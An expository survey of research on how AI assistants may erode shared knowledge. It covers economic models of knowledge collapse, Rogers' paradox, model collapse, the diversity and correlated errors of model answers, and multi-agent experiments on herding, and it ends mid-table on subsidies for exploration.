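*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the idea that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how tendons heal, is the same for everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular runner's knee, concerns one person.

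In the model, general knowledge means knowing a number that drifts at random, so old knowledge slowly goes out of date. Each person also has a number of their own. They guess both numbers, and a guess counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. A right guess about their own number is worth nothing if their guess about the general number is wrong.

A person's effort produces evidence about both numbers. A runner who works out what is wrong with their knee learns about that knee, and may also leave a useful post on the forum. But the forum has so many contributors that one post makes no noticeable difference to what the runner can learn from it. People therefore make an effort only to learn about their own case. The AI's advice is also about their own case, so it replaces their effort.

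Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own case. If the person makes an effort e and the AI's advice has precision τ, then

Y = Y₀ + λ₁e + τ,

where Y₀ is what they know without any effort or advice. General knowledge in the next period is

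X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λ₂Ie)),

where I is the number of people who pool what they learn and Σ² measures how fast the general number drifts. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ convert effort into precision.

Let G be the chance that a guess of a given precision is right, and g the rate at which this chance rises with precision. If effort costs e^α/α and being right about both numbers is worth 1 point, people choose the effort at which

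e^(α−1) = λ₁ · G(X) · g(Y).

Better general knowledge raises G(X), which makes effort more worthwhile. What others learned in the past is therefore a reason to work harder, unlike in the exponential bandit, where other people's exploration was a reason to wait. More accurate AI makes effort less worthwhile, because g(Y) falls as Y rises.

The table shows the long-run results for one set of invented values (α = 2, Y₀ = 1, λ₁ = 1, λ₂I = 10 and Σ² = 0.1).

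| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about the general question | Right about their own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 4 | 5% | 67% | 97% | 65% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 26% | 99.9% | 26% |

Moderately accurate AI advice helps people, but very accurate advice eventually leaves them much worse off than no advice. Given the general knowledge they inherit, each person does better with the AI than without it, but they pass on less of that knowledge to those who come later.

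### When shared knowledge collapses

In the table, general knowledge declines gradually as the AI improves. It can also collapse suddenly if people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives. This response is measured by the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return reduces effort by about a third.

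To see where the 4 comes from, suppose very little general knowledge is left and its precision, X, then falls to a hundredth of its current level. The effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so that effort falls to 1/10,000. The return to effort is proportional to the square root of X, so it falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1, people cut their effort to a tenth, which is far more than enough to maintain what is left, and general knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to 1/100,000, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

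If the elasticity is above 4, this trap exists even without AI, but a community that starts with enough general knowledge can stay out of it. More accurate AI raises the amount needed. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears no matter how much the community starts with, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a complete collapse. Just below that accuracy, the community could still have a substantial stock of general knowledge, so a small improvement in the AI can cause a large loss.

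If the elasticity is below 4, this trap does not exist and general knowledge settles at a single positive level, though that level approaches zero as the AI's precision rises without limit.

### Limiting how accurate the advice is

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can add random noise to the AI's advice. In the case with a trap, the best policy they find has two phases. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people go back to finding things out for themselves and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows advice again, but permanently limits its accuracy. The first phase is unnecessary if enough general knowledge remains, and useless if so little remains that it would disappear even without AI.

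This policy maximizes long-run average welfare, which doesn't count what people lose during the moratorium. The limit would also be hard to set. In very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α times the accuracy that causes a complete collapse. A trap exists only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who slightly overestimated the safe level could cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent.

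Pooling more of what people learn is a safer remedy, because it always raises welfare in this model. But the precision a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. If α is 1.2, a community ten times as large can tolerate about 0.9 more units of precision.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) also prefer better pooling, partly because they doubt that governments could enforce limits on accuracy. No developer wants to make its product worse, and countries would struggle to verify one another's compliance. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, since some professions already have rules about how members give advice.

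### People with other reasons to learn

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone is alike and works only for their own benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out people whose role is to maintain knowledge for others, such as experienced practitioners who train apprentices. Such people still have a reason to work when an AI answers a novice's question, and even a few of them would keep general knowledge above zero.

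In the table, effort at 5% of its original level keeps people right about the general question 67% of the time. If dedicated specialists always supplied that much, people with near-perfect advice about their own case would get both questions right about 67% of the time, almost as often as without AI. General knowledge would still be much worse than before, and people would gain little from the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues obtain a similar result when they add a constant flow of AI-generated knowledge. This flow prevents a complete collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces the stock of general knowledge.

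Ordinary users may have other motives too. Kallel and El Louadi point out that liability, licensing, reputation and curiosity keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* models people who gain from being listened to as well as from being well informed. The elasticity of effort therefore probably varies widely between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it, so their model can't show which fields, if any, are close to collapse.

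The evidence that people have stopped contributing is also ambiguous. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and others, who found that questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be reasoning less, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. Either way, less of their reasoning is public, although an AI company may be able to train on the chats.

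Kallel and El Louadi's other main objection is that AI itself produces general knowledge, as AlphaFold did when it predicted the structures of proteins. AI can also help people turn a private solution into something others can use, for example by writing documentation for code. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs. Finding out whether a new exercise routine works still requires somebody to try it.

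### Rogers' paradox

A simpler argument from the study of cultural evolution doesn't depend on the distinction between general and personal knowledge. In 1988 Alan Rogers described a population in a changing world whose members could either learn for themselves, which took effort, or copy somebody else without that effort. Copying spread, but in the end the population was no better off than if nobody had been able to copy.

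Suppose runners want to know which local clinic has free appointments. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. Phoning the clinics always gives the right answer but deducts 0.3 points, leaving the runner with 0.7. Copying what another runner did last month carries no deduction, but the right answer has a 5% chance of changing each month.

If half of the runners phone round, those who copy are right about 90% of the time in the long run, so copying is the better choice and more people do it. When only 20% phone, copied answers are right 79% of the time, and copying is still better. At 12%, copied answers are right 70% of the time and both choices are worth 0.7 points. If fewer people phoned, copying would be worse than phoning, and some copiers would switch back to phoning. The population therefore settles with 12% phoning and everybody averaging 0.7 points, the same as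 they would get if copying were impossible.

*Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) explains the result by noting that the payoff from learning for yourself doesn't depend on how many others do it. Since both groups do equally well in equilibrium, the copiers' payoff must fall to that fixed level. A planner would have about 38% of the runners phone round, for an average of 0.81 points. As with exploration, too few phone because those who do must do all the work of getting information that others use.

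The paradox also appears when people choose among options with changing payoffs. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reproduces it in a bandit problem where each player either only searches or only copies. In *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, Deffner and McElreath (2022) find that having a mixture of ages in the population doesn't remove the paradox. This qualifies Robbins's argument, because older people help only if they keep finding things out when it no longer benefits them, or if their knowledge is better than other people's. Their knowledge can be better in Deffner and McElreath's model if people who know the right behaviour are more likely to survive to old age.

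### Adding an AI that learns from people

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers' model. In its simulations, 1,000 people try to match their behaviour to a world that has a 1% chance of changing in each period. Learning alone carries a penalty and often fails. Learning from the AI carries no penalty, and the AI is right as often as the population was on average in the previous period.

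In the long run, about 58% of people had the right behaviour, the same as when everyone learned alone. Making other sources less attractive than the AI didn't change this. Withdrawing the AI whenever people could expect to do better by themselves didn't change it either, although people then relied on the AI much less.

Letting people reject an answer after seeing it did help. In this version, people who get a wrong answer from the AI notice and try to learn for themselves. If the AI is right 58% of the time and learning alone succeeds 63% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two works is about 84%. People who learn for themselves also bring new information into the population, which improves the AI's later answers. The benefit was smaller when the world changed very quickly.

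Collins and colleagues also let the AI learn about the world directly. This raised the population's knowledge considerably if the AI learned easily and reliably. If it learned easily but was often wrong, people ended up worse informed unless they could reject its answers.

In another version, each use of the AI lowers a person's chance of learning alone by 10%, so ten uses reduce it to about a third of its original level. The population ends up knowing less, even though people can reject the AI's answers. When people can also learn from one another, which takes more effort than learning from the AI, they gradually turn to other people and knowledge stays high.

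The choice of source may also matter in larger networks. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports simulations with several AI systems, in which directing each learner to a suitable source resolved the paradox.

### How accurate the assistant becomes

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, derives a formula for how reliable such an AI will be. People write down what they believe, and the next model is trained on what they write. Those who found out for themselves write the truth, while those who asked the AI repeat what it told them. Some of the training text may also come directly from the AI.

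Let f be the share of the text that is fresh, meaning that its writer found out the answer. Let u be the chance that a fact changes before the next model, and σ the chance that copying preserves a correct fact. If the AI is right with probability a, the next one is right with probability

a′ = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)σa].

People who find out pay c and are always right, so they get 1 − c. People who ask pay nothing and get a. As long as some people do each, the two must be equally good, and therefore

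a = 1 − c.

If finding out costs 0.3, the AI ends up right 70% of the time. A better training method doesn't change this, because people respond to a more reliable AI by finding out less for themselves. Lowering the cost of finding out to 0.1 raises the AI's accuracy to 90%.

To keep the AI at this level, the fresh share has to be

f = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − u)σ) / ((1 − u)(1 − (1 − c)σ)).

With a cost of 0.3, a 5% chance of change and perfect copying, this is 0.035/0.285, or about 12%. The result is the same as for the clinics, with an AI replacing the other runners.

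If the AI writes some of the training text, more people have to find out for themselves. When it writes 60% of the text, about 31% of people must do so to make 12% of all the text fresh. If it writes more than about 88%, it is no longer worth asking. Copying errors raise the share of text that must be fresh. If each copy has a 10% chance of losing a correct fact, that share is 29%, and it would be 19% even if the facts never changed.

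These results assume that the AI gives each answer as often as it appears in the training text. Le also simulated a model that always gives the most common answer. When a fact changes, this model keeps giving the old answer until the new one is in the majority. Its long-run accuracy was still 70%, but 32% of the text had to be fresh.

### Unequal costs and cheap checking

The conclusion that nobody benefits depends on everyone having the same cost of finding out. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the AI writes 30% of the training text, people with low costs find out and the rest ask. The person who is indifferent between the two has a cost of 0.19, so the AI is right 81% of the time.

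Somebody with a cost of 0.5 gets 0.5 points without the AI and 0.81 with it. Somebody with a cost of 0.1 still finds out and gets 0.9 either way. The average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84. People who find it hardest to learn for themselves gain the most, and they depend on the others to keep the AI accurate.

Everybody can gain if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A runner who asks the AI for a clinic can phone that clinic, losing 0.05 points, and phone the others, losing another 0.3, only if it has no appointments. If the AI is right with probability a, this runner averages 1 − 0.05 − 0.3(1 − a) points, and people who don't check average a. The two are equal when a is about 0.93, so the AI is right about 93% of the time and everyone averages about 0.93 points, compared with 0.70 before.

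Le proves that this outcome is stable. If more people check, the AI becomes more reliable and checking becomes less worthwhile, so some stop. If too few check, the AI's errors give people a reason to start again. The formula implies that, with no AI-written text, about 68% of people check and the rest just ask the AI.

Checking helps only if it takes less effort than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 in this example. A phone call may take much less than that. But checking an exercise routine means doing it for several weeks, which is almost the same as finding out whether it works. Checking is therefore least likely to help where exploration takes the most effort.

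Le tested these derivations only in simulations of the same model. The simulated people write down what they know, but many real users never report how the advice turned out. If each person writes about one randomly chosen fact, and there are as many people as facts, people write nothing about roughly 37% of the facts between one AI model and the next. The share of people who must find out for themselves then rises from 12% to about 19%.

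The paper also includes experiments with real language models, but these address a different question. Le trained successive models on a fixed mix of earlier models' output and fresh text. In one experiment, the text gave the addresses of 2,000 fictional people, who could move between one model and the next. When nobody moved and 30% of the text was fresh, models that each restarted from the same pretrained weights (the numbers a model has learned) gave the correct address for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. When 40% of the people moved each time, the models trained on the mix got only 12% right, and another 8% of their answers were addresses that had once been correct.

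These experiments support the assumptions that copying loses knowledge and that copied knowledge goes out of date. They don't test whether people stop finding out when they can ask, or whether accuracy settles at 1 − c. The largest model had 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

### When people depend on each other's work

In Rogers' model, people who find things out for themselves lose nothing when others copy them. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studies people who work in pairs and share the benefits, so each suffers if the other does worse work. It assumes that the AI gets worse as more people use it, because the AI increasingly learns from its own output.

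Suppose that you lose 2 points by doing the work yourself, and that the work gives you and your partner 2.25 points each. If everyone does this, each person gets a net 2.5 points. Using the AI takes away only 1.5 points, and at first its work is just as good, so people start to use it. With the values that Baumann and colleagues use for a strongly affected task, this continues until half of the people use the AI and its work is worth only 1.75 points to each partner. Both methods then give a net 2.25 points, which is less than everyone got before anyone used the AI.

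Baumann and colleagues prove that AI leaves everyone worse off whenever people would have done the work without it and some still do it themselves. Those who do it themselves put in as much effort as before and get as much from their own work, but they get less from partners who use the AI. In equilibrium, AI users do only as well as those who do the work themselves, so they are worse off too. For work that nobody would otherwise have done, the AI raises welfare in this model, even if its quality declines.

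### An AI trained on opinions it has influenced

An AI can also distort people's beliefs even when nobody changes how much effort they make. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers people who each receive one piece of evidence about an unknown number, then repeatedly revise their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, a process known as DeGroot learning. Everybody eventually agrees, ideally on the simple average of all the original evidence.

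Segregated groups usually don't settle on this average. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and two members of the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. The larger group should have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but has 78%, because its members hear mainly from one another.

Each period, the AI's answer mixes its previous answer with a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and people mix this answer into their own beliefs. The table shows the larger group's influence when the AI gives that group the correct weight of 67% in training. A fast AI keeps 10% of its previous answer each period, and a slow one keeps 99%.

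| How much people rely on the AI | Fast updating | Slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups give it 20% of the weight | 72% | 67% |
| Larger group gives it 1%, smaller group 90% | 88% | 69% |

In the second case, the fast AI makes the result worse than the 78% without AI. The smaller group mostly believes the AI, which soon learns its own answers back from that group. The larger group hardly listens to the AI. By the time everyone agrees, the smaller group's original evidence has almost disappeared. A slow AI preserves much of that evidence because its answers stay close to what people believed before it influenced them.

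Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether any one choice of training weights would improve learning across a range of segregation levels and every pattern of reliance on the AI. They prove that a range of weights will work if the AI updates more slowly than a critical speed, but essentially none will if it updates faster. A developer would then have to know in detail who listens to whom and who relies on the AI.

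This doesn't mean that AI companies should release new models less often. In this model, the unknown number never changes and nobody receives new evidence after the start, so an AI that updates slowly doesn't miss any new information. When Collins and colleagues varied the updating speed in a changing world, very infrequent updates made people less well informed, especially when the world changed quickly.

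Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare a single global AI with a separate local AI for each topic. In their model, there are two topics, and each group has evidence about only one. Each local AI learns only from the group with evidence about its topic, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. The researchers prove that these local AIs bring beliefs about both topics closer to the truth than having no AI would. Replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

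The single AI does worse because it has to use the same training weights for both topics. If it gives most weight to runners, it will learn a lot about knees but little about the other group's speciality. An assistant that could tell whom to trust on each subject would not have this problem, and the theorem does not rule out building one. A local system requires somebody to know in advance which group is well informed, and for an untested option there may be no such group.

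## Do shared assistants narrow what is tried?

In theory, people who share an assistant may leave good options untried, but most of the evidence so far concerns something less specific. Researchers have compared AI systems' answers on a large scale, but they know much less about how those answers affect people's choices. Two runners who get nearly the same answer from a chatbot may still do different exercises, because either can ignore the advice. If everybody does the same exercises, that is harmless as long as they are the best ones. A direct test of the theory would have to show that people try fewer options because of the assistant and get worse results. The AI experiments that measure exploration have used AI agents instead of people.

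### How varied the answers are

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 language models with up to 40 of the top Google search results on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked each model about the topics using 200 differently worded prompts. They then used another model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

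A simple count of different claims would treat a claim that appears once like one that appears a thousand times. Wright and colleagues instead use a measure from ecology, the Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that have meaning i. If 100 different claims are equally common, D is 100. If one of them makes up 90% of the total and the other 99 share the rest equally, D is only about 2.2.

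Every model scored below the search results for diversity. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 2,621 against 3,110 for search, which makes it about 16% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives this shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5. The real gap is probably wider than either figure, because the sample of search results was less complete than the samples of AI answers.

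Models that first retrieved web pages made more varied claims than the same models working from memory, with an average gain of 657 over a baseline of 940. Large models were less varied than small ones, but diversity has risen over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains from Gemma 3 and GPT-5. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues checked, the models' claims covered significantly more of the English Wikipedia than of the local-language one. A remedy described only in a language other than English may therefore be less likely to come up.

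These figures measure the range of claims a model makes, with false claims counting as much as true ones. They don't measure how much its recommendations vary. For example, an assistant could describe ten knee routines and still advise everyone to stretch.

Open-ended requests are closer to requests for advice, since they have many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 such requests, for example for a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Answers by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Answers by different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same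 motto, word for word.

Such similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20–32% of answer pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded that threshold two to three times as often. The models seem to repeat one another, but less than the raw scores suggest.

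Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time. About 80% compared time to a river, but many rarer images came up, such as a glacier or a candle. The rarer answers matter a great deal for exploration. If an assistant recommended stretching to 8,000 of 10,000 runners and other routines to the rest, 2,000 runners would still have a reason to try something different. A learning failure requires an option that hardly anybody tries, and an average similarity score doesn't show whether such an option exists.

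*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares models with people, which neither of these studies does. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, 102 people and 22 models completed three creativity tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. The models' answers resembled one another far more than people's answers did. An earlier version of the study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), reports that this remained true after allowing for related models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers. Replacing many people's own ideas with several models' ideas would therefore probably reduce variety.

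Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models from different providers that came out at about the same time. On a test of finding unusual uses for objects, the average distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 everyday open-ended requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The downward trend appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models. However, each model answered each prompt only once, and the researchers have not yet checked whether answer length or prompt wording affects the result.

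This trend is consistent with the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found. Suppose one assistant used to recommend only stretching and another only strengthening, and both now recommend the same five routines. The assistants have become more alike even though each gives more varied advice, and their users together now hear of five routines instead of two.

### Whether assistants share their mistakes

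Having several assistants protects a population from a learning failure only if they don't all make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. It focuses on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway.

In a comparison of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another comparison, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. As models improve, they may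 make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes some of the agreement to flawed questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to screen job applicants. Interviewing is a form of exploration, because a firm learns little about someone it doesn't interview. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

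Random ranking is a strange standard, though, because twenty firms that all judged applicants perfectly for the same job would interview the same quarter and reject the rest. The simulation shows that using different models leaves many applicants without an interview, but it doesn't show how many of them deserved one.

### What people choose

An assistant can affect exploration only if it changes what people do. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) started with over 110,000 real choices by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow particular pages. It then simulated the AI's choices by making, for each user, 50 pairs of pages they already followed and asking GPT-4o which page in each pair it would recommend following next. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalized version received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they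 followed, and a summary of their posts.

Matz and colleagues compared the AI's picks with random picks from the same pairs. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Generic AI | Personalized AI |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the chosen pages were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| How evenly they covered different topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| How varied their followers' personalities were | +0.12 | −0.09 |

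Both versions favoured popular pages, but the effects were small. Personalization preserved more of the differences between users but gave each user a narrower range of topics. The users already followed both pages in every pair, so the AI could not introduce them to new pages or keep them from finding any. None of them saw the AI's picks, so the picks could not influence them.

In a second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. A generic AI agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than theirs. When an agent had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, its picks were 0.74 standard deviations less popular than the person's own. So AI agents don't always favour popular options.

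Those selections were hypothetical too, but this study gave AI a chance to influence them. For some participants, ChatGPT chose the order of the items, with or without information about the person. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. This is reassuring about lists that people can browse in full. An assistant that names only three films might have more influence, because its users would have to look elsewhere for the other 147.

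### Browsing after people start to use AI chat

Browsing records from outside experiments don't suggest that AI narrows what people do. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used records from a large American panel for 2019 to 2024. After people started using AI chat, the number of different websites they visited each week rose and stayed higher. Their use of search engines also rose, but only briefly.

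Gholami and colleagues also followed the browsing of 226 people in more detail. The table shows averages for those who used AI chat.

| Tools used in a browsing session | Different websites visited |
|---|---|
| AI chat and a search engine | 20.8 |
| Search engine only | 17.1 |
| AI chat only | about 6 |

Only about 8% of these users' sessions included any AI chat, and they rarely used it without a search engine. The people who used both may have had harder questions, so the table doesn't show that AI chat broadened their search. When people went on to other websites, they spread out over more of them after using AI chat than after using a search engine.

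The larger panel allows a better comparison because people started using AI chat at different times. Suppose people who start in March go from visiting 30 websites a week to 36, while people who haven't started yet go from 30 to 32. The estimated effect of AI chat is the difference between the two increases, 4 websites a week. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups, such as one being more curious, and of changes that affect both equally, such as a major news story.

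The method assumes that without AI chat, the number of websites people visited would have changed equally in both groups. This fails if a change in people's lives leads them both to start using AI chat and to visit more websites. For example, a runner who has just hurt a knee may open a chatbot for the first time and visit a dozen medical websites in the same week. The injury would have caused both, but the extra visits would look like an effect of the chatbot. The brief rise in searches fits this explanation, and Gholami and colleagues suggest that people may turn to AI chat for more complex tasks. The lasting rise in websites visited is harder to explain this way, unless the new interest also lasted.

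The method would also miss any harm to people who don't use AI chat. If runners who use it stop posting on the forum, users and non-users both lose those posts, so comparing the two groups would not show the loss. To measure it, researchers would have to compare whole communities that start using AI at different times.

A website visit is also not a trial. Someone may read about five exercise routines and then do the one that the assistant recommended.

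### AI agents that can copy one another

With AI agents, researchers can set the payoffs and record which options the agents try. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents choose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but individual results varied. In the social condition, but not the solo one, an agent could look up what another agent had just chosen and earned before making its own choice. Each agent played for its own reward, and every decision used part of a limited allowance of tokens, the small units in which language models write text.

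In this game, simple algorithms that could watch others earned about 0.26 more per round than those that could not, mainly because they found good options sooner. The three language models did not clearly benefit from watching others, as the table of differences between the social and solo conditions shows.

| Model | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
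| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

The fall in reward per token was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS. When Jha and colleagues compared groups that had used the same number of tokens, they found no significant difference for any model.

The results for GPT-OSS come closest to what the theory predicts. Its agents tried far fewer different options when they could watch one another, and they earned less. Copying made sense for each agent, because in 93% of cases the copied option was better than the best one the agent had found alone. But when most agents copied, few kept looking for something better. An agent that simply chose whatever looked best would behave in much the same way, so this may not be strategic free-riding.

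Besides exploring too little, agents sometimes used up their tokens while deciding whom to watch, and then earned nothing in that round. Qwen agents made a valid choice in 81% of rounds in the social condition and 98% in the solo condition. Jha and colleagues also ran a version in which agents had to try an unfamiliar option, without watching anyone, in 15% of rounds. GPT-OSS agents in the social condition then tried about 1.3 more options on average, but still did no better than solo agents under the same rule.

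In another experiment, groups of five agents wrote instructions for themselves and improved them over 49 rounds. With a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, groups whose agents could copy one another ended with instructions that all descended from a single early revision, while groups whose agents worked alone had 4.8 separate lines of descent on average. Both kinds of group reached about the same accuracy, and the agents that could copy used a third fewer tokens while learning. The loss of variety did no measurable harm, at least within 49 rounds.

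The timing of copying also mattered. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, agents that copied four times over the whole run finished 2.4 percentage points more accurate than agents that copied four times in the first ten rounds. Agents that copied later were more likely to find instructions that others had already improved.

### When seeing more helps

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested a game closer to the runners' choice. Ten agents, all copies of one small model, chose between a safe option worth 10 points and an unknown one. The unknown option gave 24 points minus an 8-point fee, a net of 16 for every agent in all 20 rounds. The researchers varied how many other agents' past choices each agent could see.

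Groups earned 1,823 points on average when agents saw nobody else's choices and 2,031 when they saw everyone's, with later rounds counting for slightly less. With rounds weighted the same way, a group that always chose the safe option would have earned 1,283, and one that always chose the unknown option 2,053. The groups therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain over the safe option when agents saw no one else's choices, and 97% when they saw them all.

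This is only weak evidence against free-riding, because the game gave agents little reason to wait for one another. The first agent to try the unknown option earned 6 points more than the safe one would have given it, although it could not know this in advance. The unknown option was also better in every game, so copying an agent that had chosen it always helped. If it had sometimes been worse, seeing more might have spread mistakes.

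Ilami and Heydari also told every agent the best reward that anyone had found so far, even if it saw none of the others' choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents would have behaved if, like Ana and Ben, they had seen one another's choices but not the results.

The same agents did worse with more information when their interests conflicted. In another game, each token an agent gave to a common pool returned half a token to the giver and five to the group. The group earned 9,299 points when agents saw nobody else's contributions and 5,514 when they saw everyone's, because they copied the low contributions. Ilami and Heydari conclude that seeing others' choices tends to spread whatever the agents already find attractive.

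### How an early lead can spread

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment on music downloads. They used 13 language models and 168,480 agents, with only one model in each group. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. A song that nobody picked could not be recommended, just as a routine that nobody tries cannot build up a good record.

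Agents who saw these counts ended up with very different favourites from agents who judged independently. Hashemi and colleagues measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The gap was about nine times as large as among people in the original experiment, and about four times as large when the most popular songs also came first in the list. The first 30 agents' recommendations usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

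Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, diverged less than half as far as other models. GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was in order of popularity, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Groups of agents also recovered from a misleading start less reliably than groups of people did. In 15 of the 16 groups of people who saw download counts, choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half, while the AI groups showed no consistent improvement.

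The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to different songs from the agents, downloaded them and could sample as many as they liked. The last difference matters because agents followed the crowd less when they could pick 12 songs instead of four. The agents also earned nothing for finding a good song, so the experiment shows conformity rather than a choice to leave exploration to others.

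### What AI agents cannot show about people

Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of the same model. The experiments show what happens when such copies can see one another's choices or results, but not what happens when people who used to have many different advisers start to share one assistant.

Agents also risk less than people do. An agent that chooses badly loses some points in a game, whereas a runner who chooses the wrong routine may have a sore knee for weeks. And people differ from one another in ways that copies of one model may not. Some runners are curious or stubborn enough to try an unpopular routine, and in several of the economic models, a few such people are enough to prevent a learning failure. A group of identical agents may have no such members.

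The experiments may be a better guide to what would happen if people let AI agents choose for them. An agent that books the clinic or buys the exercise equipment would partly determine what its user tries. Even then, results from small models may not carry over to the best current ones, since Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general test of ability were less prone to herding.

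## Paying people to explore

When 20 runners each had a sore knee for one week, the first would have lost 1 point on average by trying strengthening, and the other 19 would have gained a total of 28.5 points. An obvious remedy is to pay the first runner slightly more than 1 point. If the others split this payment equally, each gives up about 0.05 points for an average gain of 1.5.

Far-sighted users need a smaller payment, because they will benefit from some of what they learn.

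### How large the payment should be

In the exponential bandit, exploring costs a user s − gp points per unit of time and brings a private benefit of b. The user will go along with the planner's scheme if somebody pays the difference:

subsidy = (s − gp) − b.

The payment is zero when the private benefit already covers the cost, and it stops at the planner's cut-off. For ten users with s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, the payments per unit of time are as follows.

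| Belief | Cost of exploring | Private benefit | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.155 |
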